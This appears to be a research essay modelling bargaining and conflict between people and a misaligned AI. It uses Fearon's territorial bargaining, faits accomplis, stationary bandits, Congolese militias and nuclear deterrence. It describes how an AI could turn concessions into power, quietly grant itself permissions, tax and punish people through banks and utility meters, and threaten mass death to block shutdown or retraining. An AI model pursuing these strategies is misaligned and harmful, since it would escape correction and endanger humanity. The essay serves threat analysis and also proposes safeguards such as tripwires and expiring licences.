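| AI's chance of winning | What the AI expects from fighting | What people expect from fighting | AI's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 30% | 24% | 56% | 24–44% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 64% | 16% | 64–84% |

The range of possible deals shifts in the AI's favor as its chance of winning a conflict rises. Where a deal falls within that range depends largely on who makes the offers (see "When a veto holder can choose the result"). An AI that would probably lose a conflict could still get more than a quarter of what is at stake if people were anxious to avoid the damage.

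Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If the AI puts its chances at 70% and people put them at 40%, the AI won't accept a share below 56% and people won't offer one above 52%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, because AI test scores don't translate into odds of victory and nobody has fought a war like this before. A deal can also fail because one side expects the other to break it. That danger is greatest when the deal makes one side stronger.

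### Bargaining over power itself

A ransom payment changes the balance between two sides only a little, but strategic territory can change it a lot. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that divide territory again and again:

1. In each period, State 1 sets a new division of the territory. State 2 can accept it or go to war.
2. If they fight, one state eliminates the other. The odds depend on how much territory each held before the latest change, because State 1 has not yet had time to use what it took.
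3. If State 2 accepts, State 1 turns its new land into military strength and has better odds in the next period.

State 1 takes just enough territory that State 2 is no better off fighting. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and State 1 gains a further share of c(1 − δ)² in every period. *c* is the cost of a war to State 2, measured in periods of owning all the territory, and δ is State 2's patience score, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model.

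If *c* is 1 and δ is 0.9, State 1 takes an extra 1% of the territory each period. Starting from an even split, State 2 disappears without a war after 50 periods. If State 2 is more patient and δ is 0.95, State 1 takes only 0.25% each period and State 2 lasts 200 periods.

State 2 knows what is happening throughout. If territory didn't affect military strength, it would give up 10% immediately and nothing afterwards. Because State 2 knows that each loss will weaken it, it concedes less at a time, but it still loses everything in the end.

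This changes if extra territory adds less strength. Suppose an even split still gives even odds of winning a war, but each extra 10% of the territory adds only 5 percentage points to those odds. With the same war costs and a patience of 0.9, State 1's gains shrink and stop when it holds 70%. State 2 loses land faster than it loses strength, so it becomes more willing to fight over what remains.

If each extra 10% of territory instead adds 20 points, the starting position determines the outcome. State 1 takes everything if it starts with more than 40%. If it starts with less, it has to give away its land bit by bit until it has almost nothing, even though it makes all the proposals.

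In Fearon's model, states go to war mainly in two situations. In the first, gaining a small piece of territory would suddenly make a state much stronger. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. A state may fight rather than surrender such territory, because its opponent can't credibly promise not to exploit it. In the second, the territory can't be divided finely enough, and a patient state would rather fight than give up even the smallest available piece. In both, war also requires that one side be strong enough to prefer fighting to the present division.

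Powell (2006) argues that much the same problem underlies preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic assets. In each, a state fears that its opponent will be stronger later and won't keep today's bargain. But avoiding war doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side. In Fearon's simplest case, State 2 ceases to exist even though the bargaining succeeds every time.

### A worked example

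The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people will concede any share of control up to the AI's chance of winning an open conflict, *p*, plus 0.1 for the damage a conflict would do them. The AI's chance starts at 0.1 and rises with what it has already gained:

p = 0.1 + k × (share already conceded)

The number *k* measures how well concessions convert into power. When *k* is 1, each 10% of control adds 10 percentage points to the AI's chance of winning.

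| Value of *k* | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 37.5% | 38.75% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 35% | 46% | 55% | 61% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The first demand is the same size in every row, so people couldn't tell from it how large the AI's share would become. When *k* is below 0.8, the share stops at 0.2 / (1 − *k*), and above 0.8 it reaches 100%. When *k* is 0.5, the share stops at 40%, with the AI having a 30% chance of winning a conflict.

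The people in this example consider only the current round. If they thought ahead, as the states in Fearon's model do, they would concede less each time, but the outcome would still depend on how effectively the AI could turn each concession into power.

Better backup supplies would reduce the damage people expect from a conflict. If that damage were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the AI's share would stop at 30% when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, the AI would still get everything, but in seven rounds instead of five.

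### Which concessions turn into power

The rankings below cover several kinds of concession an AI might ask for. They are rough judgements and depend on what the AI can already do.

| Concession | How much power it adds | How easily people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Continued operation | Little at first, but it buys time | Easily, while people control the off switch |
| Legal protection | Little at first, more if courts can block a shutdown | By changing the law, which may take months or years |
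| Computing power | A lot, since the AI can run more copies and do more research | Easily if the chips are in buildings people control |
| Access to accounts and networks | Potentially a lot, and quickly | People can cancel passwords but may miss hidden copies |
| Control of machines | The most, if the machines can guard and repair its servers | With difficulty, perhaps only by force |

A concession is most dangerous if it gives the AI a lot of power and people can't undo it. Computing capacity adds a lot of power, but a city that rents an AI some servers can switch them off. If the AI also has network access, it may have copied itself elsewhere before the city does so. Two concessions that seem manageable separately can therefore be dangerous together.

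Control of machines could cause the kind of jump in power found in Fearon's model. While an AI depends on human technicians, each extra robot makes it only a little stronger. Once the robots make it self-sufficient, people can no longer pressure it by refusing to work for it. They would have a strong reason to fight before the AI reached that point if they could see it coming, but nobody knows where it is, so they might pass it during an ordinary round of concessions.

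Continued operation looks like the mildest request in the table. Its value depends on what the AI does with the extra time and how much stronger AI systems become in the meantime.

### Taking without asking

An AI might take some of these things without asking. This would be a fait accompli, a deliberate change to the existing situation that one side makes without the other's prior consent. The other side must then accept the change or try to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, mentions states that widen a patrol route or build fortifications.

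States have gained territory this way far more often than by threats. Between 1918 and 2016, they seized territory by fait accompli 112 times and gained it by threats only 13 times, according to a December 2017 study by the political scientist Daniel Altman, summarised in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). These figures leave out failed attempts, so they don't show which method is more likely to work (on how often threats succeed, see "Threats that deter and threats that compel").

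Altman has since extended the research to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, but now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war.

An AI that ran a company's servers might give itself permission to start extra copies of itself. By the time anyone noticed, the copies might be handling customers' orders, and removing them would disrupt the business. The AI would not have made a threat or a demand, so the staff would have had no obvious moment to refuse.

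But faits accomplis are often reversible. The targets of land grabs immediately try to take the territory back in about two-thirds of cases, and most of these attempts succeed. Targets tend to hold back when the territory isn't vital. People may hold back from reversing an AI's gains for the same reason, because a few extra permissions may not look vital even if they make the next gain much easier.

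### Bargains with an AI that keeps improving

In Fearon's model, one side grows stronger because of what the other gives up. An AI could also grow stronger without any concession, and Goldstein argues that this would make bargains between AIs and people unusually hard to keep.

He gives three reasons to expect this growth. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain abilities suddenly. Finally, AIs may increasingly help develop better AIs, so each improvement speeds up the next.

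In the worked example, a deal with *k* at 0.5 leaves the AI with 40%. That deal won't last if further development raises the AI's starting chance of winning.

| AI's chance of winning before any concession | Where its share stops if *k* is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% |

People who expected this would have a reason to fight early. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to attack early would have a reason to strike first.

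Some of the things an AI would bargain over directly affect its power. Being allowed to improve itself a little would make it a little more powerful, while accepting an off switch would make it weaker. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult because each side would be bargaining away its ability to enforce the deal.

This may not have to end in war. Two sides can bargain over the growth itself, as when a state gives up a weapons programme to reassure its neighbours. People also have more control over an AI's growth than Israel had over Iraq's, because for now they decide which systems to train and how much computing power to use. Goldstein himself recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, but every developer would have to observe the cap, including those who expect to profit by breaking it.

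Progress may also weaken a particular AI if its developer plans to replace it with a newer model. Such an AI might want to make a deal quickly, or to fight while it still could.

Goldstein notes that in Fearon's model, gradual shifts in power are less likely to cause war than sudden ones. But if an AI's power rose smoothly, people might avoid war by conceding a little each year until they had nothing left to concede.

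### Rights for AIs: a settlement or a first slice?

People and AIs might avoid this path if both gained more from peace than from victory. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that, to bring this about, AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies do.

Salib and Goldstein begin with the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer will want to retrain or switch off even a partly misaligned AI. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, for example, the developer would prefer a replacement with 80% overlap. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to disable it. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both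 would be better off if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because people can't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs become more capable. The right also makes the AI better off only by making people worse off. An AI that used a threat to win a promise of non-interference would have roughly this kind of right, and the same reasons not to trust the promise.

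Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In one example, people give an AI some computing power to use for its own purposes, and it gives them a cure for a deadly cancer. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce, unlike a general promise not to destroy each other, since after a war there might be nobody left to sue. Billions of such deals could make peace worth much more to both sides than victory. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter them with fines.

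Suppose, using invented numbers, that trade is worth 10 a year to an AI and that it values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 100. Winning a conflict would be worth 200 after the damage, and losing would leave it with nothing. The AI prefers peace as long as its chance of winning is below 50%. If trade were worth 16 a year, it would prefer peace until that chance reached 80%. Private-law rights are therefore a lasting settlement only if the value of trade grows with the AI's power.

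Small concessions could also help the AI's power grow. In the cancer example, people give the AI computing power as payment, which is one of the easiest concessions to turn into more power. If the AI had the right to own property, it could keep buying computing power, and then buy machines. No single purchase would break a contract or give anyone a reason to object. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AIs would use their rights to empower themselves, but argue that the incentives for peace are strong enough to make harm less likely than it seems. Their argument depends heavily on whether those incentives last.

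The comparison with companies also has a limit. A company needs human staff and can't enforce its property rights without human courts. An AI needs both for now. If it could someday do without them, the threat of a fine would deter it much less.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful trading partners for longer than many expect. Even if AIs became better at every job, they might gain by leaving less valuable work to people and spending their own time on more valuable work. This is a good reason to think an AI would rather hire people than do every job itself, but it doesn't show that the AI would rather pay people than take their land and electricity. People would still need some way to defend themselves against that.

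These objections don't rule out rights for AIs, but they are a reason to be careful about what AIs could buy. For instance, an AI might be allowed to earn money for projects it chooses, but not to own chip factories or power stations. That would give it something to lose while keeping *k* low, though it might not satisfy an AI that wanted those assets most of all.

### Limits people could hold to

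Fearon observes that no state can credibly threaten a war over a small enough concession. In his model, though, the only alternative to conceding is all-out war. People have less drastic ways to refuse an AI, such as canceling a password, shutting down one group of servers or letting a contract expire. If these options remain open, people can refuse a small demand without risking everything. An AI that persuaded people to give up those options would gain more than what it demanded, because every later refusal would be more dangerous.

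A limit is also easier to defend if everyone can recognise when someone has crossed it. Schelling, whom Goldstein discusses, pointed out that armies can observe a shoreline as a boundary without negotiating, but are likely to argue about moving a line drawn partway across a plain. Limiting an AI to 10,000 chips is like drawing the line on the plain, because an increase to 10,100 would hardly seem worth fighting over. A rule that no AI may hold the passwords to a power station is more like the shoreline, because holding even one password would clearly break it.

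Goldstein worries that a war with AIs would lack many of the boundaries that restrain human wars, since AIs may have no cities or civilians. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a visible border to respect. The border might be easy to recognise, but an AI with its own territory could build servers and factories beyond people's reach, so this concession might be easier to turn into power than anything it replaced.

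Announcing a limit isn't enough to prevent small encroachments. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argues that challengers exploit grey areas in their opponents' red lines. A rule against an AI "copying itself", for instance, might leave it unclear whether the AI could train a smaller model to do the same work. In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research firm, Altman recommends deterring and reversing faits accomplis rather than trying to defend everything, and calls tripwires "often the best policy tool" for deterrence. Altman cites the precedent of West Berlin, where the small Western garrisons couldn't have stopped a Soviet invasion but would have drawn their governments into the fight.

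For an AI, a tripwire might be a rule that its servers shut down automatically if it gives itself any permission. According to the slides, placing a tripwire can itself be provocative, and there is also the question of whose troops should serve as one. For an AI, the equivalent question is who should control the trigger. A company that would lose millions of dollars in a shutdown might quietly disable it, so an outside regulator might be a better choice.

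Expiry dates can remove some of the advantage of a fait accompli. If an AI has a one-year licence to use computing power, its permission ends without anyone having to act. The AI has to ask for a renewal, and if it keeps using the servers without one, it has openly broken the rule. But licences easily become a formality, because people renew them each year to avoid the inconvenience of stopping. Reviewers would need to compare what the AI controls now with what it controlled several years ago, not just last year.

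People also have to add up concessions made by different organisations. Suppose that copies of one AI work for ten companies, and each company gives it 4% of the total control in dispute. If the copies act together, the AI has gained 40%. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that refuses may lose business to one that agrees. If the companies reported these concessions to a common regulator, it could at least see the total and refuse the next concession on behalf of them all.

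## When extortion has turned into government

A gang that burns down one shop can collect weekly payments from the rest of the street without burning down another. If it also keeps other gangs away and settles quarrels between shopkeepers, it has begun to govern the street. Some states started in much this way, and they are the best historical evidence that the power to hurt can become lasting control. But their founders had other means besides threats, and an AI would need some equivalent of those.

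### States as protection rackets

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that governments often fit this definition, because they provoke or exaggerate the dangers that they tax people to avert. In his idealised account, a European state grew in four steps:

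1. A lord defeats his neighbours and dominates a territory.
2. To pay for the fighting, he takes money, food and men from the people living there.
3. To keep taking them, he has to destroy or buy off local rivals who could claim the same things.
4. This work leaves behind tax offices, police and courts, which help him raise more for the next war.

Tilly borrowed an example from the historian Frederic Lane to show why some people were content to pay. A prince spends £50 million on keeping enemies out and subjects obedient, collects £75 million in taxes and keeps the difference. A merchant who pays him £10 for safe access to foreign markets still does well if rival merchants have to pay their own princes £15.

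The third step took generations. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the English lords and demolished their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in the 1620s, and it took about another half-century to succeed. Even then, no king could govern a large population with soldiers alone. Until the French Revolution, European rulers depended on local landowners and magistrates, who might join a rebellion, and used tax exemptions and honorary offices to keep them loyal. Ordinary people resisted too, and rulers granted them rights, courts of appeal and assemblies to get their cooperation.

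Tilly admitted that his essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He also thought most European attempts to build a state had failed, so the states that survived are a poor guide to the odds of success.

One of his illustrations is Denmark, which controlled the entrance to the Baltic. Its kings extorted a toll from passing ships for more than four centuries, from the 1420s until 1857. But the toll gave them no say in how Amsterdam or London was governed, and after they raised it too far, the Dutch sent a fleet in 1645 and made them lower it.

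### Why a bandit might settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why a thief might choose to provide order. When many roving bandits raid the same villages, each takes whatever he can find, so people stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out does better by staying and taking a regular share, becoming what Olson called a stationary bandit.

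Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village would grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed it, and that the villagers choose to grow one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Sacks grown | Bandit takes | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bandit stops at 50% because a higher rate would bring him less. He also gains from protecting the village. If guards would double the harvest, his take would rise from 25 sacks to 50, so he would spend up to 25 sacks on them. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to a roving bandit known as White Wolf.

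A bandit who expects to leave soon may gain more by seizing property than by taxing it. Suppose he can seize a mill worth 60 sacks or leave it running and collect 10 sacks a year in tax. The tax would bring him 100 sacks over ten years but only 30 over three, so if he expects to leave in three years, he takes the mill. Olson concluded that even a settled ruler behaves like a roving bandit again when he has no reason to care about the future.

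Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's bandit behaves like a profit-maximiser, while real ones such as Stalin and Mao did not. The objection matters for an AI because its goals might have little to do with income from people. If it didn't want a share of what people produced, a secure position would give it no reason to look after them.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

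The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of large parts of the east in the 1990s, and militias, foreign-backed groups and units of its own army competed for the mines. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) used two jumps in mineral prices to find out when such groups settle down and govern.

His surveyors reconstructed what had happened since 1995 in 239 villages and 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, where they trained local "history specialists", interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, and then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. For each year they recorded whether an armed group had attacked the place, held a monopoly of violence there, taxed it or provided security. People may misremember events from 15 years earlier, but comparing several accounts reduces this problem.

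Coltan is an ore that electronics manufacturers use. In 2000, when Sony announced its PlayStation 2 console, buyers pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe asset. Congolese armed groups had caused neither rise, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare places that had each mineral with places that didn't.

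Coltan is easier for a group to tax than gold. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which are easy to spot at a roadblock. A miner's daily gold weighs between 0.1 and 10 grams, and miners hide it.

| | When coltan rose | When gold rose |
|---|---|---|
| Where armed groups settled | At the mines | In the villages where miners' families spent the money |
| What they taxed | Sacks leaving the mine | Permission to work, and sales at food markets |
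| Tax administration in the villages | They dismantled it | They built it up |

The share of coltan areas under attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, and many groups then stayed to tax and guard the mines. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of control, taxation and security at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. The coltan effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could export the ore, and lasted three to six years, well beyond the peak in world prices.

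Some groups became elaborate governments. By September 2017 one militia, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 adults for each member. It took censuses, collected a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits, and punished theft and tax evasion. It set its business tax at 10% to compete with the Congolese state's rate.

Whether villagers gained depended on who ruled them. Households owned more cattle, held more weddings and attracted more newcomers when a militia or an army unit controlled the village than when nobody did. Foreign-backed groups brought no such benefit. Groups may have chosen villages that were doing well, so Sánchez de la Sierra also looked at what happened when a 2003 peace agreement led some groups to leave. The advantage of militia rule remained. Olson's reasoning explains why the groups settled, but their ties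 to the villagers also affected how they behaved.

The agreement also shows that this kind of rule can be fragile. By 2005 the main foreign-backed group and the regional militias had abandoned most of the places they had controlled. Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found in *On the Ends of the State* that when a later military operation permanently stopped armed groups from taxing certain villages, the groups began to plunder them violently. They no longer had a reason to preserve the villages but could still attack them.

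### Gangs in Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a well-organised government that collects plenty of tax, unlike the remote Congolese villages, which had almost no state. Yet more than 350 small gangs, called combos, occupy nearly all of the city's low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Most combos punish theft and settle disputes between neighbours, and they charge for these services. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019. In about a third of the low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, people said the combo was the leading provider of security and dispute resolution.

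If gangs govern because the state is absent, more policing should push them out. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a 1987 change in the city's internal borders, which brought some blocks closer to a police and municipal headquarters than similar blocks across the new border. Over the following decades the city almost tripled its police per resident, so the closer blocks should have gained most from the increase.

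By 2019, residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer reported 23% more combo rule. The increase was concentrated near profitable drug markets, and in less profitable areas the gangs didn't seem to react. In interviews, combo leaders said that a quiet neighbourhood gives the police fewer reasons to enter, so governing it protects drug sales. They also believed that governing made residents loyal, but the survey found no sign of this. In neighbourhoods with strong drug markets, people's opinion of the gangs fell as combo rule grew.

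In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues also described an experiment in which the city governed selected neighbourhoods more intensively for two years, but gang rule did not decrease. We cannot tell from either test what an all-out effort to remove the gangs would do, since residents of the closer blocks noticed only moderate improvements in what the state provided.

The combos never defeated the Colombian state. They survive by making themselves less trouble to tolerate than to remove, and the city still levies taxes and runs schools around them. They also need a business worth protecting, such as retail drug sales, to have a reason to provide order. Gangs in El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, have offered residents little order or justice and have been more repressive.

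### What the rulers had besides a threat

Four conditions recur in these cases. The table sets each one against an example of what happened without it.

| Condition | Where rulers had it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger force drives the ruler out | Remote Congolese villages; Medellín, where the state tolerates the combos | Congolese groups that an army stopped from taxing began to loot |
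| The ruler can see and tax what people produce | Coltan in sacks | Groups couldn't tax gold at the mine and had to follow the money to the villages |
| The ruler has agents who collect and punish | The NDC-R, with one member for every 16 taxed adults | France had to send its own railway workers to the Ruhr in 1923 |
| People cannot easily leave or get help | Villages hours on foot from the mines they depend on | Germany paid the Ruhr's workers to refuse orders, and other powers pressed France to leave |

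Viking attacks on England show how much the first and third conditions matter. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, the English king Æthelred II five times paid Scandinavian armies to stop fighting between 991 and 1012, and the payments rose from 10,000 pounds of silver to 48,000. Repeated threats won the raiders growing payments but no part in governing England. The Danish prince Cnut gained that power in 1016 by winning a war for the kingdom. To rule it, he relied on the tax system that English kings had built, which he used to collect 72,000 pounds and later a regular tax to pay for his fleet.

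### What occupiers took from industrial countries

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies if they repress opposition and compel the defeated to collaborate. Factories need skilled workers, who can go slow or sabotage machines, so a modern economy might seem much harder to rule by force than a mine or a medieval kingdom. Liberman tested this idea on the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe.

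France under the Vichy government is an extreme example. Germany left French ministries, banks and police in place and made them pay for the occupation. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarises research on the payments, France paid far more, and much faster, than Germany had paid in reparations after the First World War. The researchers thought this was probably the most a conqueror could extract while leaving a state intact.

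The German occupation of France is the best evidence that an AI could rule through threats. An industrial country already has people who collect taxes, keep records and punish disobedience, so whoever controls the top officials doesn't have to build a government. But in 1940 French officials had just seen the German army defeat their own, and German troops were in Paris.

The Ruhr occupation was much less secure. French and Belgian troops entered this coal region in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government printed money to support them. Germany gave up its resistance in September as its currency collapsed, and coal deliveries resumed. But Britain and the United States wanted a settlement, and the last troops left in 1925. Liberman is right that force could get coal out of the Ruhr, though France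 couldn't keep using force there for long.

Local leaders also have reasons to refuse. In *To Dictate the Peace*, Marcum (2015) argues that elites in an occupied country expect compliance to hurt them at home and abroad. He contrasts the successful Allied occupation of France in 1815–18 with the American failure in Iraq in 2003–08. The international relations scholar Alex Danchev was sceptical of Liberman's confidence. In *Vassals can be good for you*, he asked whether conquest was profitable in places such as Bosnia and Chechnya.

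How long these occupations lasted depended heavily on the armies behind them. Allied armies ended Germany's rule over most of Europe within about five years. Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted more than four decades, but the communist governments there fell quickly in 1989 once it was clear that Moscow wouldn't send troops to save them, even though their police, tax offices and party members were still in place. An AI that ruled through frightened officials would need a threat as reliable as an army.

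### Which conditions could an AI meet?

An AI inside a country's banking and electricity metering systems could see what people produce much more easily than a militia could. It could record every payment and take a small share of each without posting anyone at a roadblock. People who noticed might switch to cash or barter, much as miners hide gold, but people in a modern city would find it hard to do all their business that way.

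It could also punish people individually. A utility with remotely controlled meters can disconnect a single house, and a bank can freeze a single account. Unlike causing a blackout, cutting off one disobedient official requires the AI to sacrifice almost nothing, and the AI can do it again the next day. Such punishments resemble a tax collector's powers more than a siege, and they make AI rule more plausible than a threat to black out the whole city does.

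But these punishments work only inside the network. An electrician can bypass a meter, friends can lend money, and a government can order a bank to reopen an account on paper. To prevent these workarounds, or to check that a school was teaching what it demanded, the AI would need people or machines on site. If the NDC-R's ratio applied, ruling a city with a million taxed adults would take about 62,000 agents. Automatic records might cut that number greatly, but the AI would still need to trust the remaining agents. Like the landowners who served European kings, they could change sides, and they would know which buildings the police should search.

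The condition about force would be the hardest for an AI to meet. The armed groups in Congo mostly faced a weak state, while an AI would face governments with armies, which could enter a data centre or cut its power. An AI might survive as the combos do, by keeping its services reliable and its demands small enough that nobody thinks it worth removing. That could last for years, but it would limit what the AI could ask for, because a government that tolerates a gang's control of a few streets would have far more reason to act against an AI taking control of its banks.

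People under an AI could get outside help more easily than Congolese villagers could. If the AI controlled one country's networks, neighbouring countries could send engineers, generators and soldiers. If it controlled every country's networks, that help would be gone, but every government would have the same enemy.

One of Olson's arguments favours the AI. He thought people rarely overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off without him, since each rebel bears the full risk and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. But this applies to people who are not organised, and a functioning state has already solved the problem by paying police and soldiers out of taxes. An AI would have to break up or take command of the state's organisation before it could count on people's reluctance to act.

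An AI that expected its developer to replace it would also have a short time horizon. By Olson's reasoning, it would take what it could quickly, like the bandit with three years left, and have little interest in keeping the economy healthy. The Congolese villages suggest that if people trying to remove it blocked its income but left it able to do damage, it might turn to plunder. It would be safer to cut off its access to power stations and banks before its income, or to cut off both at once.

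Even a successful AI ruler might not get its way on everything. European kings had to grant courts and parliaments to the people who supplied their taxes and soldiers, and an AI that needed human labour could face the same pressure. Tilly noticed that many newer states got their weapons from foreign backers instead of bargaining with their own people, and that their armed forces faced far fewer restraints. An AI whose machines could supply everything it needed would have even less reason to bargain.

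## Threatening catastrophe to prevent shutdown or retraining

An AI that extorted resources from a country would still have to keep soldiers and engineers away from its servers. It might try to deter them with a threat so terrible that no government would dare to test it, as nuclear-armed states do to prevent attacks.

Carl Shulman described how an AI could use such a threat in his 2023 conversation with Patel. People who discovered that their AIs were working against them would probably consider destroying the server farms. Shulman asks whether they would do so once the AI had shown that it could kill most of the people in their own country and every other. He says such an AI would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". Governments negotiate more cautiously with a nuclear power than with a criminal, and he expects them to be similarly cautious with the AI.

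Patel objected that governments should prefer losing most of their people to losing all power, since the AI obviously means to take over. Shulman answered that the choice wouldn't seem so clear to leaders, who would be weighing certain death now against a future in which they might catch up with the AI, or it might keep its promises to treat people well.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI can't make humanity lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could.

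### Asking people to do nothing

Because the AI only wants people not to shut it down or retrain it, it has the advantages of deterrence over compellence. It doesn't need to set a deadline, and an official who backs down can say he never planned a shutdown. But the AI in Shulman's scenario also wants time to build robots, and asking people to accept new factories is a demand for change.

The AI wouldn't have to threaten human extinction, which would be much harder to cause than mass death. Researchers writing in Scientific American judged that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Governments would surely fear much smaller disasters than these. But if the AI carried out a threat of mass death, the survivors would have strong reason to destroy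 it, and some would know where its servers were.

### Making the threat believable

A weapon can't deter people who don't know it exists. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand", which could help launch its missiles if an attack had killed its leaders, but it kept the system secret. The dead hand may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait during a crisis, but it couldn't deter Americans who had never heard of it.

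Nuclear states have proved their power with test explosions. An AI would find it harder to prove its power, because people know that it can fake documents and videos, and hoaxers could claim to be an AI with a weapon. It might let experts examine part of what it had built, but this could help them trace the rest or prepare a defence.

The weapon must also survive an attempt to disable it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race to build highly capable AI, includes a formula for deciding when a first strike pays in a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the attacker's gain if it does, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of striking. If waiting is safe, the attacker is indifferent when

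πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The attacker strikes only if it would gain more than this. The required gain rises with the damage from a failed strike and falls as success becomes more likely. The paper argues that this kind of deterrence fails in a race between states, because the loser would have no way to retaliate. An AI with a catastrophic weapon could retaliate, but people might not think waiting was safe. If they expect to lose *W* by leaving the AI in place, the required gain falls to (I + (1 − π)D − W) / π.

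The table uses illustrative values of 1 for the cost of striking and 100 for the damage.

| Chance that the strike disarms the AI | Gain needed if waiting is safe | Gain needed if waiting costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | None |
| 90% | 12 | None |
| 50% | 102 | 22 |
| 10% | 910 | 510 |

"None" means that people would strike just to get back to where they were before the threat. An AI is therefore safest if its weapon is hard to find and people expect it to take little from them. Threatening mass death would make it hard to convince people that it will take little.

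### Threats left to chance

Carrying out the threat would kill many of the people who run power stations and make chips, so an AI that still needed them would probably destroy itself too. Shulman thinks the prospect of destroying itself might restrain an AI less than it restrains a government, because developers constantly create and delete copies of the AI during training, and its goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. But some copies would still need a base from which to rebuild industry. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a powerful AI outside human control might not respond to the prospect of retaliation at all. That would make the AI hard to deter and its own threats easier to believe.

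An AI that did fear the disaster would have trouble making its threat credible, a problem Schelling studied in nuclear strategy. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) devotes a chapter to "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network illustrates the idea with two people at the top of a cliff, one of whom will win a prize as soon as the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump and drag the other down, but either can dance closer and closer to the edge until the one less willing to risk a fall gives in.

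Each side should hold firm as long as the chance of catastrophe, *q*, is below L / C, where *L* is what it loses by giving in and *C* is what it loses if the catastrophe happens. Assuming it loses nothing if it holds firm and the other side yields, its average loss from holding firm is *qC*, so it should hold firm when *qC* is less than *L*.

If an AI would lose 30 from being retrained and 80 from a catastrophe, it will accept up to about a 38% risk of catastrophe to avoid retraining. If people would lose 90 from the catastrophe, which side gives way depends on how much people expect to lose by leaving the AI alone.

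| People's expected loss if they leave the AI alone | Highest risk they will accept | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | People |
| 30 | 33% | People |
| 60 | 67% | The AI |

An AI could win this contest if it wanted only to keep running, but it would probably lose if people expected it to take most of what they have.

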